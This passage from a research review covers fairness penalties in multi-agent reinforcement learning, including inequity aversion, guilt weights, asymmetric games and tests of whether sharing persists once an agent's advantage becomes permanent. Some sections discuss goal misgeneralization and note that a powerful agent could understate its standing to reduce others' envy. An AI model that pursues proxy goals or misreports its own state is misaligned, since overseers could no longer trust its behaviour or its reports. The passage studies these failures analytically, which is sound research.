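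Mohamed and colleagues suggest that estimates worked better than true rewards because true rewards make the temporary gap between eaters and cleaners look too important. With a strong penalty for being ahead, agents that saw the true rewards stopped eating altogether, as the calculation with traces would predict once the effective weight exceeds 1. The tuning procedure therefore chose a weak penalty for them.

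The comparison with five agents also mixes two changes, because the agents that used estimates had the look-ahead and those with true rewards did not. The look-ahead roughly doubled the harvest of the agents that used estimates, so without it they would have harvested less than those with true rewards. With seven agents, those using estimates without the look-ahead harvested 1,069 apples, compared with 345 for those with true rewards, but the two methods used different penalty weights. The experiments show that agents can learn to share without seeing one another's rewards, but not that hiding the rewards makes agents fairer.

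The look-ahead hurt performance when agents saw only a 15 × 15 area of the map. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents without memory then harvested no apples, although their estimates of the others' rewards were accurate. Agents with true rewards also harvested none with the look-ahead, compared with 573 apples without it. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that an agent with a limited view misjudges what another is about to earn, and then reacts to a reward gap that does not exist.

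In their seven-agent version of Harvest, inequity aversion worked poorly with both true and estimated rewards. With true rewards, agents in some runs fined one another so heavily that the average total was −1,935. With estimates and the look-ahead, the average total was 271, slightly above the 211 for agents that learned only from their own rewards, but the poorest agent's average fell from 28 apples to almost none.

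In the five-agent version of their third game, Escape Room, three agents must each lose 1 point to hold a lever so that the other two can leave through a door and earn 10 each. Inequity-averse agents with estimates and the look-ahead reached the highest possible total of 17, but the same three took the loss in every episode. The traces restart with each episode, so they keep no record of who took the loss last time.

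To spread the loss among the agents, the researchers gave each one a record of every agent's estimated rewards over many episodes and reduced the value of further gains for agents that had been ahead. In a version without the look-ahead, the poorest agent gained 1.27 points per episode on average instead of losing 1. The group's total reward fell to 13.1 because the agents did not coordinate whose turn it was, and the wrong number of them often went to the lever.

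This approach suggests another use for role-symmetric self-play. An agent can judge another's position only if its reward model has learned from similar experiences, which it gets by playing the weak role. An agent trained only in the strong role would have to guess. Mohamed and colleagues did not test this, and their main experiments gave every agent the same reward for the same event.

### Taking the weights from people

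Designers usually choose the weights by trial and error. Mehta and Shah (2026) instead tried to estimate a guilt weight from human data in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*. They used an existing experiment in which 40 people chose between a safe payment and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes. Sometimes the choice affected only the participant, sometimes it also affected a partner, and sometimes the partner chose for both. Participants regularly rated their happiness from 0 to 100.

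The weight is the extra drop in happiness after a partner's bad outcome when the participant, rather than the partner, made the choice. The estimate was 1.118 with a standard error of 7.39, which gives a 95 per cent interval from about −13 to 16, so the data do not show whether the effect exists. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the result is not statistically significant and treat the estimate as a starting value.

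They then trained two agents on a similar task, in which the agents took turns choosing for 20 rounds. If the chooser picked the lottery and the partner received less than the lottery's average payout, the chooser received a penalty equal to the guilt weight times the shortfall. Unlike the Fehr–Schmidt term, this penalty ignores the chooser's own payoff, so a chooser that loses as much as its partner is still penalized.

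| Guilt weight | Safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 15.0% |
| 1 | 39.8% |
| 1.118 | 45.9% |
| People choosing for themselves and a partner | 48.4% |

The experiment suggests that guilt can change a strong player's behaviour even when the partner has no power to refuse. The average difference between the two agents' total rewards also fell, from 2.55 with no guilt to 1.55 with the estimated guilt weight.

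The close match with people is less convincing. Mehta and Shah trained the agents only once for each weight, so the difference between weights of 1 and 1.118 could be due to chance. The units also differ. The estimate is in happiness points per bad outcome, but the training reward multiplies it by an amount of lost payoff, so even a precise estimate would need converting.

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates of the Fehr–Schmidt weights from 40 articles. The average α was 0.47 and the average β was 0.33, with large differences between studies and between people. In studies that estimated both, α was larger than β only about 40 per cent of the time, although Fehr and Schmidt assumed that α is never smaller than β.

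An agent with these average weights would refuse offers below 2.4 units in the ultimatum game and give nothing in the dictator game. Human dictators give about 2 units on average because people's weights differ. In the distribution that Fehr and Schmidt originally assumed, which Nunnari and Pozzi restate, 40 per cent of people have a β of 0.6 and the rest have 0.25 or less. The first group would give 5 units and the others nothing, for an average of 2.

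The assumed distribution of α also explains why a selfish proposer would make a generous offer to a stranger. In that distribution, 30 per cent of people have an α of 0, 30 per cent have 0.5, 30 per cent have 1 and 10 per cent have 4. An offer of 3 units would succeed 60 per cent of the time and earn the proposer 4.2 on average. An offer of 4 would succeed 90 per cent of the time and earn 5.4, while an offer of 5 would always succeed and earn 5. A proposer who feels no guilt would therefore do best by offering 4.

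Some people have a β high enough to make them share even when the other player has no veto, but averaging the weights hides them. A designer who wants a single agent to share without a veto has to give it an effective β above ½, which is more guilt than the average person shows in these experiments.

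## Setting the penalty when agents are unequal

Inequity aversion penalizes unequal payoffs. That works when agents have the same opportunities, because an agent that earns more has probably taken more. But if one agent has a lasting advantage, two agents can behave identically and still earn different amounts, and the penalty then pushes them to close a gap that neither caused. Demir and colleagues trained agents in four unequal games, found that the usual penalties sometimes encouraged aggression, and proposed three fixes.

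### Why comparing raw rewards can backfire

Their simplest example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers. The second prisoner has a previous conviction, which adds five years to every sentence:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **First defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Defecting saves either prisoner one year whatever the other does, so both face the usual dilemma. Mutual cooperation leaves a gap of five years between their sentences. The gap is smallest, at two years, when the first prisoner cooperates and the second defects, so a penalty for unequal outcomes favours that defection. Let α be the weight on being behind. If the first prisoner cooperates, the second one's utility is −6 − 5α for cooperating and −5 − 2α for defecting. Defecting is already better at α = 0, and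 its advantage grows with α.

The penalty treats a difference in rewards as a sign of a difference in conduct, which is safe only if the agents are interchangeable. Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a formal test. Two agents are of the same type if putting one in the other's place, with states, actions and observations relabelled to match, preserves the value of every possible policy. Agents can fail this test even when they all receive the same reward, so equal rewards do not show that agents are equally placed.

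Demir and colleagues use a simpler definition: a dilemma is asymmetric if the players differ in any of the four payoffs for cooperating or defecting. The same player doesn't have to be ahead in every outcome. For example, one game they take from earlier research on people gives the players 10 and 13 for mutual cooperation, but 7 and 6 for mutual defection.

### Unequal versions of Coins and Harvest

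In Coins, a red and a blue agent collect coins of both colours. Any coin earns 1 point, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2 points, so cooperating means collecting only one's own colour. The researchers' version of Harvest has ten agents, and a hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps. They changed each game in two ways:

| Game | What differs between the agents |
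|---|---|
| Coins, unequal rewards | One agent earns 1.5 per coin and loses 3 when the other takes its coin. The other earns 0.5 and loses 1. |
| Coins, biased spawning | After one agent takes the other's coin, only its own coins appear for 25 steps. |
| Harvest, unequal rewards | Five agents earn 1.5 per apple and five earn 0.5. |
| Harvest, unequal beams | Five agents have a wider beam. |

The researchers checked that each version was still a social dilemma by preventing some agents from defecting and comparing returns. In every version, both types of agent got higher returns by defecting. In the two versions with unequal actions, both types got the same return when no agent could defect, because the advantage affects returns only through defection.

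Each agent learned separately, using a neural-network form of Q-learning, and kept its type throughout. Some agents learned only from their own rewards, some also had inequity aversion, and some had social value orientation. This last method sets a target for the ratio between an agent's own reward and the average reward of the others. It uses the same fading totals of past rewards (traces) as inequity aversion and expresses the ratio as an angle:

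θ = arctan(others' average trace / own trace)

The agent loses w × |target − θ| at each step, where w is the weight of the penalty. Demir and colleagues set the target to 45°, so the penalty is zero when the agent earns as much as the others do on average.

### How the penalties failed

In Coins with unequal rewards, agents without a social penalty took every coin they could reach and averaged about zero, as expected from the payoffs. If half the coins each agent takes belong to the other, the high-reward agent gains 1.5 per coin it takes and loses 3 on half the coins its rival takes, an average loss of 1.5 per coin. Inequity aversion produced some cooperation but worked less well for the high-reward agent, and social value orientation helped only a little.

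In Harvest with unequal rewards, inequity aversion made low-reward agents stop moving, and high-reward agents collected the apples. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalty, and a rough calculation with their settings supports them. Suppose every agent eats one apple every four steps. The average traces settle at about 3.4 for high-reward agents and 1.1 for low-reward ones. With α = 3, a low-reward agent then loses about 3.8 points per step for being behind and gains only 0.125 from its apples. Eating would narrow the gap and reduce the penalty, so the agents had no incentive to stop. More likely, the penalty was so large that they could barely learn from the apples.

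This outcome looked good on one standard measure, sustainability, which is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. Sustainability was high among the high-reward agents because half the group had stopped competing for apples.

Social value orientation failed differently in the same game. If all ten agents eat equally many apples, the angle is about 65° for a low-reward agent and 32° for a high-reward one, so both miss the 45° target even though they behave identically. A low-reward agent can lower its angle by reducing what the others earn. Hitting a high-reward agent is an effective way to do this, because that agent loses about 94 per cent of its trace during 25 steps out of play. Demir and colleagues found that both types fired equally often but that high-reward agents spent more time out of play, and concluded that low-reward agents were targeting them. The totals do not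 show who hit whom, but the penalty gives only low-reward agents a reason to behave this way.

With unequal beams, inequity aversion improved returns and reduced conflict compared with selfish learning, but it widened the gap between the two types of agent. This is probably because envy gives agents that fall behind a reason to fire, as in the original Harvest experiments, and a wide beam makes firing more effective. Misleading comparisons are a less likely cause, because agents that cooperate equally in this game earn equal rewards. Unequal means of punishment can therefore make the penalty widen the gap even when equal payoffs are a reasonable target.

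### Scaling rewards to each agent's own range

The first repair measures how well an agent is doing relative to its own best and worst results:

scaled reward = (reward − own lowest) / (own highest − own lowest)

The first prisoner's payoffs run from −3 to 0, so −1 becomes 2/3, or 0.67. The second prisoner's run from −8 to −5, so −6 also becomes 0.67. The full table is now symmetric:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
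|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 0.67, 0.67 | 0, 1 |
| **First defects** | 1, 0 | 0.33, 0.33 |

Demir and colleagues use the scaled values only in the social penalty and leave the agents' ordinary rewards unchanged. If the first prisoner cooperates, the second one's utility is now −6 for cooperating and −5 − β for defecting, where β is the weight on being ahead. Cooperating is therefore better if β is above 1, whereas with raw payoffs no value of α would make it better. Scaling does not always favour cooperation, because the gap is also zero when both prisoners defect. Mutual defection therefore counts as perfectly fair, and neither prisoner has a reason to be the first to change.

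In Coins and Harvest, the agents do not know their best and worst possible results in advance, so they use the highest and lowest values their own traces have reached so far.

### Heavier weights and local estimates

The second repair gives agents with more influence a heavier social penalty. It multiplies an agent's α and β, or its w for social value orientation, by a number φ that the designer chooses for each type of agent. The idea is that an agent whose actions affect others more should meet a stricter standard. Demir and colleagues used these multipliers:

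| Game | Types of agent | φ, inequity aversion | φ, social value orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, unequal rewards | Low, high | 4, 12 | 2, 6 |
| Coins, biased spawning | Standard, biased | 13.5, 8 | 4.5, 1.5 |
| Harvest, unequal rewards | Low, high | 4, 6 | 1, 1.5 |
| Harvest, unequal beams | Standard, wide | 4, 6 | 1, 1.5 |

The second row does not fit the stated principle. The biased agent has the lighter penalty, even though its action is stronger because taking a coin also changes which coins appear next. This may be because the bias does not help it. When both agents were selfish, the biased agent earned less, because after each of its defections only its own coins appeared for a while, and the standard agent took most of them. Influence can therefore be hard to judge even in a game with only two agents.

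Because φ multiplies both weights, it also makes an influential agent more envious when it falls behind. A designer who wants a powerful agent to share without becoming quicker to punish would have to raise β alone.

The third repair removes the need to know everyone's rewards at all times. Each agent keeps an estimate of every other agent's scaled standing and records when it was last current. When another agent is in view, that agent reports its present standing and passes on its most recent estimates for agents out of view. This suits agents with a limited view, but it relies on honest reports. A powerful agent could reduce its neighbours' envy by understating how well it is doing, and Demir and colleagues did not test false reports.

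### What the repairs improved

With all three repairs, both penalties worked better in all four games. In Coins with unequal rewards, inequity-averse agents of both types learned to collect only their own coins, and did so faster than before. With biased spawning, they reached full cooperation much sooner. In Harvest with unequal rewards, the low-reward agents started moving again, firing decreased, and high-reward agents no longer spent extra time out of play under social value orientation. With unequal beams, the two types earned similar returns and conflict decreased.

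The experiments are good evidence for the package, which beat the original methods across ten training runs per condition, but they do not show how much each repair contributed, because Demir and colleagues never tested the repairs one at a time. Local estimates could make no difference in Coins, where both agents see the whole grid. In Harvest with unequal beams, the two types had similar reward ranges, so scaling had little to correct, and the heavier weights may have mattered more. The researchers also chose φ separately for each unequal game but checked the original methods' settings in the equal versions, so some of the improvement could come from this extra tuning.

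The study also leaves open whether an agent that learned to share while roles rotated would still share if it then kept the stronger role. The results show that a suitable penalty can make agents with a permanent advantage cooperate, but those agents held the high-reward role throughout training and learned how to behave while in it.

### Does a permanent gap count as fair?

Range scaling also changes which outcomes are penalized. Suppose two agents split ten apples equally, and each apple is worth 1.5 to one agent and 0.5 to the other. If either could in principle receive all ten, their ranges are 0 to 15 and 0 to 5. Both agents then have a scaled reward of 0.5, so the penalty is zero even if the first agent keeps getting three times as much reward as the second indefinitely.

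The argument for accepting this is that the penalty should depend on what an agent does. Both agents took the same number of apples, and the richer one did not choose its reward function. Equalising payoffs would also lower the total payoff from 10 to 7.5, because most of the apples would go to the agent that values them less. In the experiments, trying to equalise raw rewards led some agents to give up and others to attack.

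Demir and colleagues support their approach by comparing it to progressive taxation, in which people who earn more contribute more. The comparison fits the heavier weights for influential agents but fits range scaling poorly. A progressive tax reduces the gap between high and low incomes, while scaling removes that gap from the calculation. The heavier weights don't restore it, because multiplying a scaled gap of zero by φ gives zero.

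Mohamed and colleagues got a similar outcome without scaling. In one version of their Cleanup experiment, two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. Each agent estimated the others' rewards using its own values, so equal numbers of apples looked like equal outcomes to everyone. The inequity-averse agents ate nearly equal numbers of apples and cleaned nearly equal amounts, so the two high-value agents earned about twice the return of the rest. The poorest agent earned 224 points on average, compared with 117 when agents saw the true rewards.

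Agents that saw the true rewards did not correct for the difference in values either, and their high-value agents ended with about twice the return. Mohamed and colleagues point out that this was a weak test because they reused penalty weights chosen for agents with equal values. They add that a stronger penalty for being ahead might have made the agents respond.

The case against scaling is that it excuses an advantage regardless of its source. In the prisoner example, scaling removes the extra five years from the comparison whether they reflect a past crime or an unjust law. If an agent inherited its strong position, scaling makes that luck part of the standard used to judge the agent.

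Measuring each agent's range from its past results makes this worse, because those results depend on how others have treated it. Suppose the strong player in the dictator game has only ever given between 0 and 2 of the 10 units. Its own results run from 8 to 10, and the weak player's from 0 to 2. A split of 9 and 1 puts both players halfway up their ranges, so the split incurs no penalty. Using the full range of possible results, 0 to 10 for both, would give scaled values of 0.9 and 0.1. Demir and colleagues' measurements show that behaviour affects the ranges. In Coins with biased spawning, the biased agent had a larger range because its defections led the other agent to defect too.

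Economists have debated similar scaling for people. *On the fair division of a random object* (2019) describes relative utilitarianism, which scales each person's utility from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best and then maximises the sum. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) gives one practical reason to do this, which is that nobody can dominate the total by reporting enormous utilities. It also notes the classic objection that adding utilities requires comparing them between people.

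The choice of scale can decide whether an outcome counts as fair, as *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) found for allocation policies. In the example above, dividing each player's result by its own best result, without subtracting the worst, gives 0.9 and 0.5, so the same split no longer looks fair. *On the fair division of a random object* notes that scaling is unnecessary when people measure their utilities in money and can transfer it, because cash payments can then achieve fairness. Plain division games are close to this case because a unit is worth the same to both players. Scaling makes more sense when rewards are in units that nobody can compare or exchange.

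### Equal outcomes for individuals or groups

Other methods keep unscaled outcomes and treat lasting gaps as a problem. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, assume that all agents have an equal claim and require each one's outcome to stay within a set distance of the group's average. They argue that a single inequality score can hide which agents lose out. Their method records how far each agent lies outside the permitted band:

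excess = max(|outcome − average| − τ × average, 0)

where τ sets the width of the band. Suppose four agents complete 10, 10, 10 and 2 jobs, and τ is 0.25. The average is 8 and the band runs from 6 to 10, so only the last agent is outside it, with an excess of 4. The method then adds up how far each agent's excess lies from the average excess, which is 1 here, and halves the total. This gives a score of 3.

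The score is 0 for every two-player split, however unequal, which is a serious flaw for games between a strong and a weak role. If the players receive 9 and 1, for example, both are 4 units from the average, so their excesses are equal. The score is also 0 when half of a group earns 1.5 each and the other half earns 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues suggest scoring agents above and below the average separately, which would reveal these gaps.

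Their training method is useful because the designer sets a limit on inequality instead of guessing a penalty weight. The weight rises while the inequality score is above the limit and falls when it is below. In a game where four agents share one server, adding this method to an existing algorithm cut the score by about 40 per cent, while server use fell only from 98 to 95 per cent. The division of server time improved but was still very unequal, with the best-served agent's share falling from 0.83 to 0.61 on average and the worst-served agent's rising from almost nothing to 0.03.

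In *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare groups instead of individuals. Their method, Fair-PPO, adds a penalty to a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. One part of the penalty grows with the gap between the groups' average past rewards, and the other with the gap between their predicted future rewards. In their berry-collecting game, half the agents can move only every second turn. La Malfa and colleagues treat this as an impairment that should not affect what an agent earns. Range scaling would instead let it affect earnings, because a slow agent's smaller harvest would lower the standard it is judged by.

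One variant of Fair-PPO has the designer specify which differences between agents are legitimate, such as a preference for red or blue berries. It then compares fast and slow agents only with others that have the same preference. A designer could treat a permanently strong role the same way by deciding which of its advantages justify a higher reward.

In La Malfa and colleagues' earlier version (2025), Fair-PPO reduced the gap between fast and slow agents by up to 50 to 60 per cent. At the fairest setting, however, the fast group lost 56 per cent of its reward and the slow group 53 per cent. If the fast group had originally earned 100 and the slow group 60, these losses would leave them with 44 and about 28. The gap would shrink by 60 per cent, but the slow group's earnings would rise only from 60 to 64 per cent of the fast group's. Most of the apparent gain in fairness would come from both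 groups earning less.

The later version also includes a hospital simulation, in which three agents manage patients with and without mobility impairments. The setting that most reduced the gap between the two groups cut it by 22 per cent compared with ordinary training, but the hospital treated 35 per cent fewer patients. With another setting, the gap fell by 3 per cent and the hospital treated almost as many patients as with ordinary training. In the berry game, La Malfa and colleagues trained separate policies for fast and slow agents, so here too no policy learned from both positions.

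## Predicting and testing behaviour in a permanently stronger role

None of the experiments described so far trained a policy in rotating roles and then gave it the stronger role permanently. We can still work out when a selfish agent would have a reason to keep sharing, and list what else the policy may have learned that could keep it sharing when it has no selfish reason to.

### How often a strong agent must expect to be weak

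Suppose two agents play the division game repeatedly. In each round, a new draw makes the first agent weak with probability p and strong with probability 1 − p. Every unit the strong agent gives becomes three units for the weak one. Each agent gives all 10 units when it is strong, as long as the other has always done the same. After a single refusal, neither agent gives again.

While the giving lasts, the first agent gets 30 units when it is weak and nothing when it is strong, an average of 30p. After a refusal, it keeps 10 units when it is strong and gets nothing when it is weak, an average of 10(1 − p). Continued giving is therefore worth 30p − 10(1 − p) = 10(4p − 1) units in each future round, while refusing now saves 10 units. If δ is the discount factor (the γ of the learning rules), all future rounds together count as much as δ/(1 − δ) rounds played now. Giving pays if

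δ/(1 − δ) × (4p − 1) ≥ 1

which simplifies to 4pδ ≥ 1.

| Chance of being weak, p | Lowest δ at which giving pays |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 or less | none |

At δ = 0.9, an agent needs at least a 28 per cent chance of being weak to gain by giving. An agent that is always strong has no such chance (p = 0), so it never gains by giving, however much weight it puts on the future. When one agent is usually strong, the other is weak more often and has more reason to keep the arrangement going, so the usually strong agent is the one to end it.

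The size of the gift makes no difference because it cancels out of the inequality, but the tripling matters a great deal. If the weak agent received only the units given, 4p − 1 would become 2p − 1, which is zero when the agents are strong equally often. Even two agents that count only units, swap roles fairly and never forget a refusal would then have no selfish reason to share 10 units.

Long turns in the strong role have a similar effect to a low p. If the agents swap roles every k rounds, an agent at the start of its strong turn gains by giving only if 3δᵏ ≥ 1. At δ = 0.9, this holds only for turns of up to 10 rounds. An agent can therefore lose its selfish reason to give even when roles still swap regularly.

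All this describes an agent that knows p and acts on it. A trained network may do neither.

### Four things a policy may have learned

Consider a policy that offers 5 of the 10 units throughout training, with rotating roles and a partner that can refuse. At least four different things could explain the offer:

- **Reciprocity.** The policy shares with partners that have shared with it.
- **Fear of the veto.** Low offers failed during training, so the policy avoids them.
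- **Habit.** The policy makes an even offer whenever its observations resemble those it had in training.
- **A general disposition to share.** The policy favours an equal split because of the outcome itself, whoever its partner is and whatever the partner can do.

In training, these are indistinguishable. They lead to different predictions for a frozen policy once the conditions change:

| What the policy learned | Its strong role becomes permanent | The veto goes | It is told the role is permanent |
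|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Shares at first, may stop | Keeps sharing | May stop at once |
| Fear of the veto | Keeps sharing | Stops if it can detect the change | Keeps sharing |
| Habit | Keeps sharing if little looks different | Keeps sharing if little looks different | Hard to predict |
| Disposition to share | Keeps sharing | Keeps sharing | Keeps sharing |

It is uncertain whether a policy based on reciprocity would keep sharing, because a permanently weak partner never has a chance to share back. The policy would continue if it shares until a partner refuses, but stop if it needs regular gifts in return. Telling it that the roles are permanent would affect its behaviour only if it learned in training that the chance of swapping roles matters.

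There is already some evidence that the threat of a veto can produce fair offers. The proposers that Zheng and colleagues kept in one role throughout still learned to offer 5 to responders that could refuse. A designer who sets the guilt weight β above the threshold for giving hopes to produce a disposition to share that doesn't depend on a veto. A high envy weight α produces fair offers only when the responder can refuse.

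A researcher can sometimes tell which explanation is right by inspecting what a simple agent has learned. The proposers that Zhang and colleagues trained had separate tables for payoff and fairness. After a round in which both sides had chosen 5, the payoff table could still favour the low offer on average, but the fairness table outweighed it. Ignoring the fairness table would therefore show what such a proposer would do without its concern for equality. A neural network trained on the sum of both rewards has no separate fairness component to ignore.

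Showing the strong player more about the weak player's situation does not necessarily help either. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), one agent has food and can pass some to a partner, and both must keep their energy at a healthy level. When the agent with the food could see its partner's energy level but had no reward tied to it, it rarely passed anything, much like an agent that could not see the level. When its own reward depended on the partner's condition, it shared food and both survived for long periods. Agents with both the information and the reward passed food more often when the partner was running low. The results come from 20 training runs in which the same agent always held the food. They suggest that telling a strong agent how badly the weak one is doing will change its behaviour only if its training already gave it a reason to respond.

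### Goals that fit only in training

Researchers call one version of this problem goal misgeneralization. A policy remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a mouse in a maze. The designer rewards the mouse for reaching cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner during training. A policy that heads for the corner earns almost as much reward as one that looks for the cheese, so training may produce either. When the cheese is somewhere else, the first policy still navigates competently to the corner.

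They prove that this can happen whenever situations that separate the two goals are rare enough in training. In practice, training stops at a policy that is only close to the best possible, and ignoring rare situations can lower performance by less than the remaining gap. In their experiments with ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal in two of three environments until about 10 per cent of the training mazes separated the goals. In the third environment, 1 per cent was enough. No more than 2 per cent was enough in an earlier experiment they describe.

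The same arithmetic applies to sharing. Without a veto, a strong agent with a guilt weight of β = 0.6 gets a total reward, including the penalty, of 5 if it gives half and 4 if it gives nothing. A policy that shares only when the partner can refuse therefore loses 1 unit of reward in every game without a veto. If one training game in a hundred has no veto, the average loss is 0.01 units per game, which noise could easily mask.

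This explanation applies only if the reward still favours sharing in the new situation. An agent rewarded only for its own units earns the most by giving nothing once the veto is gone. If it stops sharing, its behaviour still fits its reward, and the designer was wrong to read its earlier offers as fairness. If it kept sharing, it would have generalized wrongly by the standard of its reward, though the weak player would benefit.

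Agents' behaviour in new situations follows patterns, so it is worth testing. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in a maze. They then offered each agent pairs of objects, most of which it had never had as a goal, and used its choices in some pairs to give every object a score. For about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, although the reward did not favour shape.

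A habit of sharing could likewise depend on a feature that happened to stand out, such as the label for the strong role or the appearance of a familiar partner. The experiment covered one type of network in one kind of maze, with one training run per agent, so it doesn't show which features would matter in a division game. It does suggest that researchers could use a policy's behaviour in a well-chosen set of test conditions to predict its behaviour in other conditions.

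### Frozen policies and continued learning

A frozen policy can respond only to what it observes, but a policy that keeps learning after deployment also responds to its rewards, which may no longer include the intrinsic reward that made it share. For example, a company is unlikely to reward its bargaining agent indefinitely for the supplier's satisfaction.

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, tested what happens when extra rewards stop. They had two learners play three social dilemmas while a separate planning agent handed out rewards and punishments to encourage cooperation. After 4,000 episodes they switched the planner off and let the learners continue for another 4,000. The table shows the average probability of mutual cooperation over ten runs:

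| Game | Never any planner | With the planner | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

In Stag Hunt, the best response to a cooperator is to cooperate, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, and neither player gains by switching once they reach it. In Chicken, exploiting a cooperator gives a slightly higher reward than cooperating, and the outcome varied widely between runs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always gives a higher reward, and cooperation collapsed. These learners adjusted only their probability of cooperating and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not reciprocate. The results therefore don't rule out that agents with memory would sustain cooperation for longer.

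The dictator game resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma because the strong player always earns more by keeping everything. The ultimatum game is closer to Stag Hunt because the strong player can keep making equal offers without an intrinsic reward, as long as the weak player refuses lower ones. But a weak player that keeps learning may start to accept lower offers, and the strong player would then earn more by making them.

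The planner's payments had fallen almost to zero by the end of training because there was so little defection left to punish. An inequity-aversion penalty can likewise look unnecessary when it is still needed, because an agent that always splits evenly never incurs it. Suppose a Q-learner has learned the dictator game with β = 0.6, a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight on later rounds. Its table holds a value of 5 for giving half and 4 for giving nothing. If the designer then removes the penalty, giving half still earns 5, but giving nothing now earns 10. The first time the agent gives nothing at random, the value of that action rises to 4.6. The second time, it rises to 5.14, which is higher than the value of giving half, so the agent stops sharing.

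More experience of sharing can slow this down if the agent retains it. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model an agent that learns whether to complete a task or follow a rule of conduct from how often its environment has rewarded each. They show that the longer an agent has learned to follow the rule, the more task-only training it takes to reverse that learning. But the agent can start breaking the rule well before the reversal is complete, and an agent with limited memory is more vulnerable.

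In a simple version applied to sharing, an agent starts with 100 records of rounds that rewarded sharing, and chooses to share or keep everything in proportion to how many records favour each. After 25 rounds that reward only keeping, it keeps everything 20 per cent of the time, and after 100 such rounds, half the time. If it remembers only the latest 50 rounds, it keeps everything half the time after 25 rounds and every time after 50. Brennan and colleagues' experiments with small neural networks also suggest that retaining experience matters, but they do not show that large language models work the same way.

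Brown and Young's maze agents still valued features of their first goal after being trained on a second, which seems to point in the opposite direction. But the object from the first stage was absent during the second, so the agents' preference for it didn't reduce their reward, and training did little to remove it. A strong agent that keeps learning loses reward in every round by being generous. Early training is therefore more likely to have a lasting effect on behaviour that doesn't reduce later rewards than on behaviour that does.

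### Training regimes and deployment conditions

To test whether learned fairness lasts, a researcher can train policies in several ways and then run each of them under the same set of deployment conditions. Four training regimes separate the effect of rotating roles from that of the penalty:

| | Own reward only | Own reward and a guilt penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed roles** | A | B |
| **Rotating roles** | C | D |

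Every regime should include the veto, and every policy should play the same number of games in the strong role. A policy that rotates between roles spends only half its games in the strong role, so if all policies played the same total number of games, it would get half as much practice in that role as a policy that always plays it.

If agents from C share more than agents from A in the permanent strong role, rotation increased sharing by itself. If agents from D share more than agents from B, rotation increased sharing beyond the effect of the penalty. A further regime with rotating roles and only the envy penalty would be useful, because agents trained in it should make equal offers while the veto lasts and stop once it is removed.

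The deployment conditions then change three things, separately at first and then together:

| Condition | Role | Veto | Told the role is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Rotates | Yes | No |
| Permanent role | Always strong | Yes | No |
| No veto | Rotates | No | No |
| Message only | Rotates | Yes | Yes |
| All three | Always strong | No | Yes |

In the fourth condition the message is false, which separates the effect of believing that a role is permanent from the effect of experiencing it. The remaining three combinations are also worth running. For example, reciprocity and the veto may each be enough to support sharing, in which case sharing would end only if both were removed. The extra conditions take little compute with frozen policies, since nearly all the compute goes into training.

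If the input that marks a permanent role is always zero in training, the policy doesn't learn what a one means. One solution is to give the policy the probability that it will be weak in the next round, vary this between 0.3 and 0.7 during training, and set it to 0 in the test. The researcher can do the same with the probability that a refusal takes effect. The test still goes beyond the training range, but it uses inputs that the policy has learned to use.

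Lowering the chance of being weak step by step would be more informative than cutting it to zero at once. In the game with tripled gifts, selfish reciprocity at δ = 0.9 predicts that giving stops once that chance falls below about 28 per cent, while a disposition to share predicts no such drop in giving.

### Controls

A change in the strong agent's gifts could come from a change in its partner's behaviour. Scripted partners avoid this problem, for example one that accepts everything and one that refuses anything below 5. The researcher should also include partners from separate training runs, to detect conventions that work only between agents trained together. In Melting Pot, Agapiou and colleagues put a few trained agents among a majority of unfamiliar agents in some tests, and a few unfamiliar agents among a majority of trained ones in others. The first arrangement would test whether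 a strong agent shares with a group with its own habits.

To test whether a message works through its meaning, experimenters should give some policies an equally unfamiliar signal that means nothing. If these policies' gifts fall as much as they do with the real message, the novelty caused the drop, and the policies had probably learned a habit.

An agent may also give less because the new situation is unfamiliar. Hughes and colleagues' apple games can help rule this out, because pressing the button lowers the agent's own reward in Dictate apples but not in Give apples. An agent that presses it only in Give apples has learned how to share but does not do so when sharing lowers its own reward. If it presses the button in neither game, it may not have learned what the button does.

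Testing the effect of continued learning requires three copies of each trained policy. One stays frozen, one keeps learning with its intrinsic reward, and one keeps learning without it. If only the last copy stops sharing, the missing reward is the cause. If both learning copies stop, the stronger role was enough to undo the behaviour even with the reward in place.

A researcher could extend the test to behaviour over many steps by using Demir and colleagues' version of Harvest, in which agents have unequal beams. The researcher would assign the wide beams at random in each training episode, then give them permanently to the same agents.

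### What to measure

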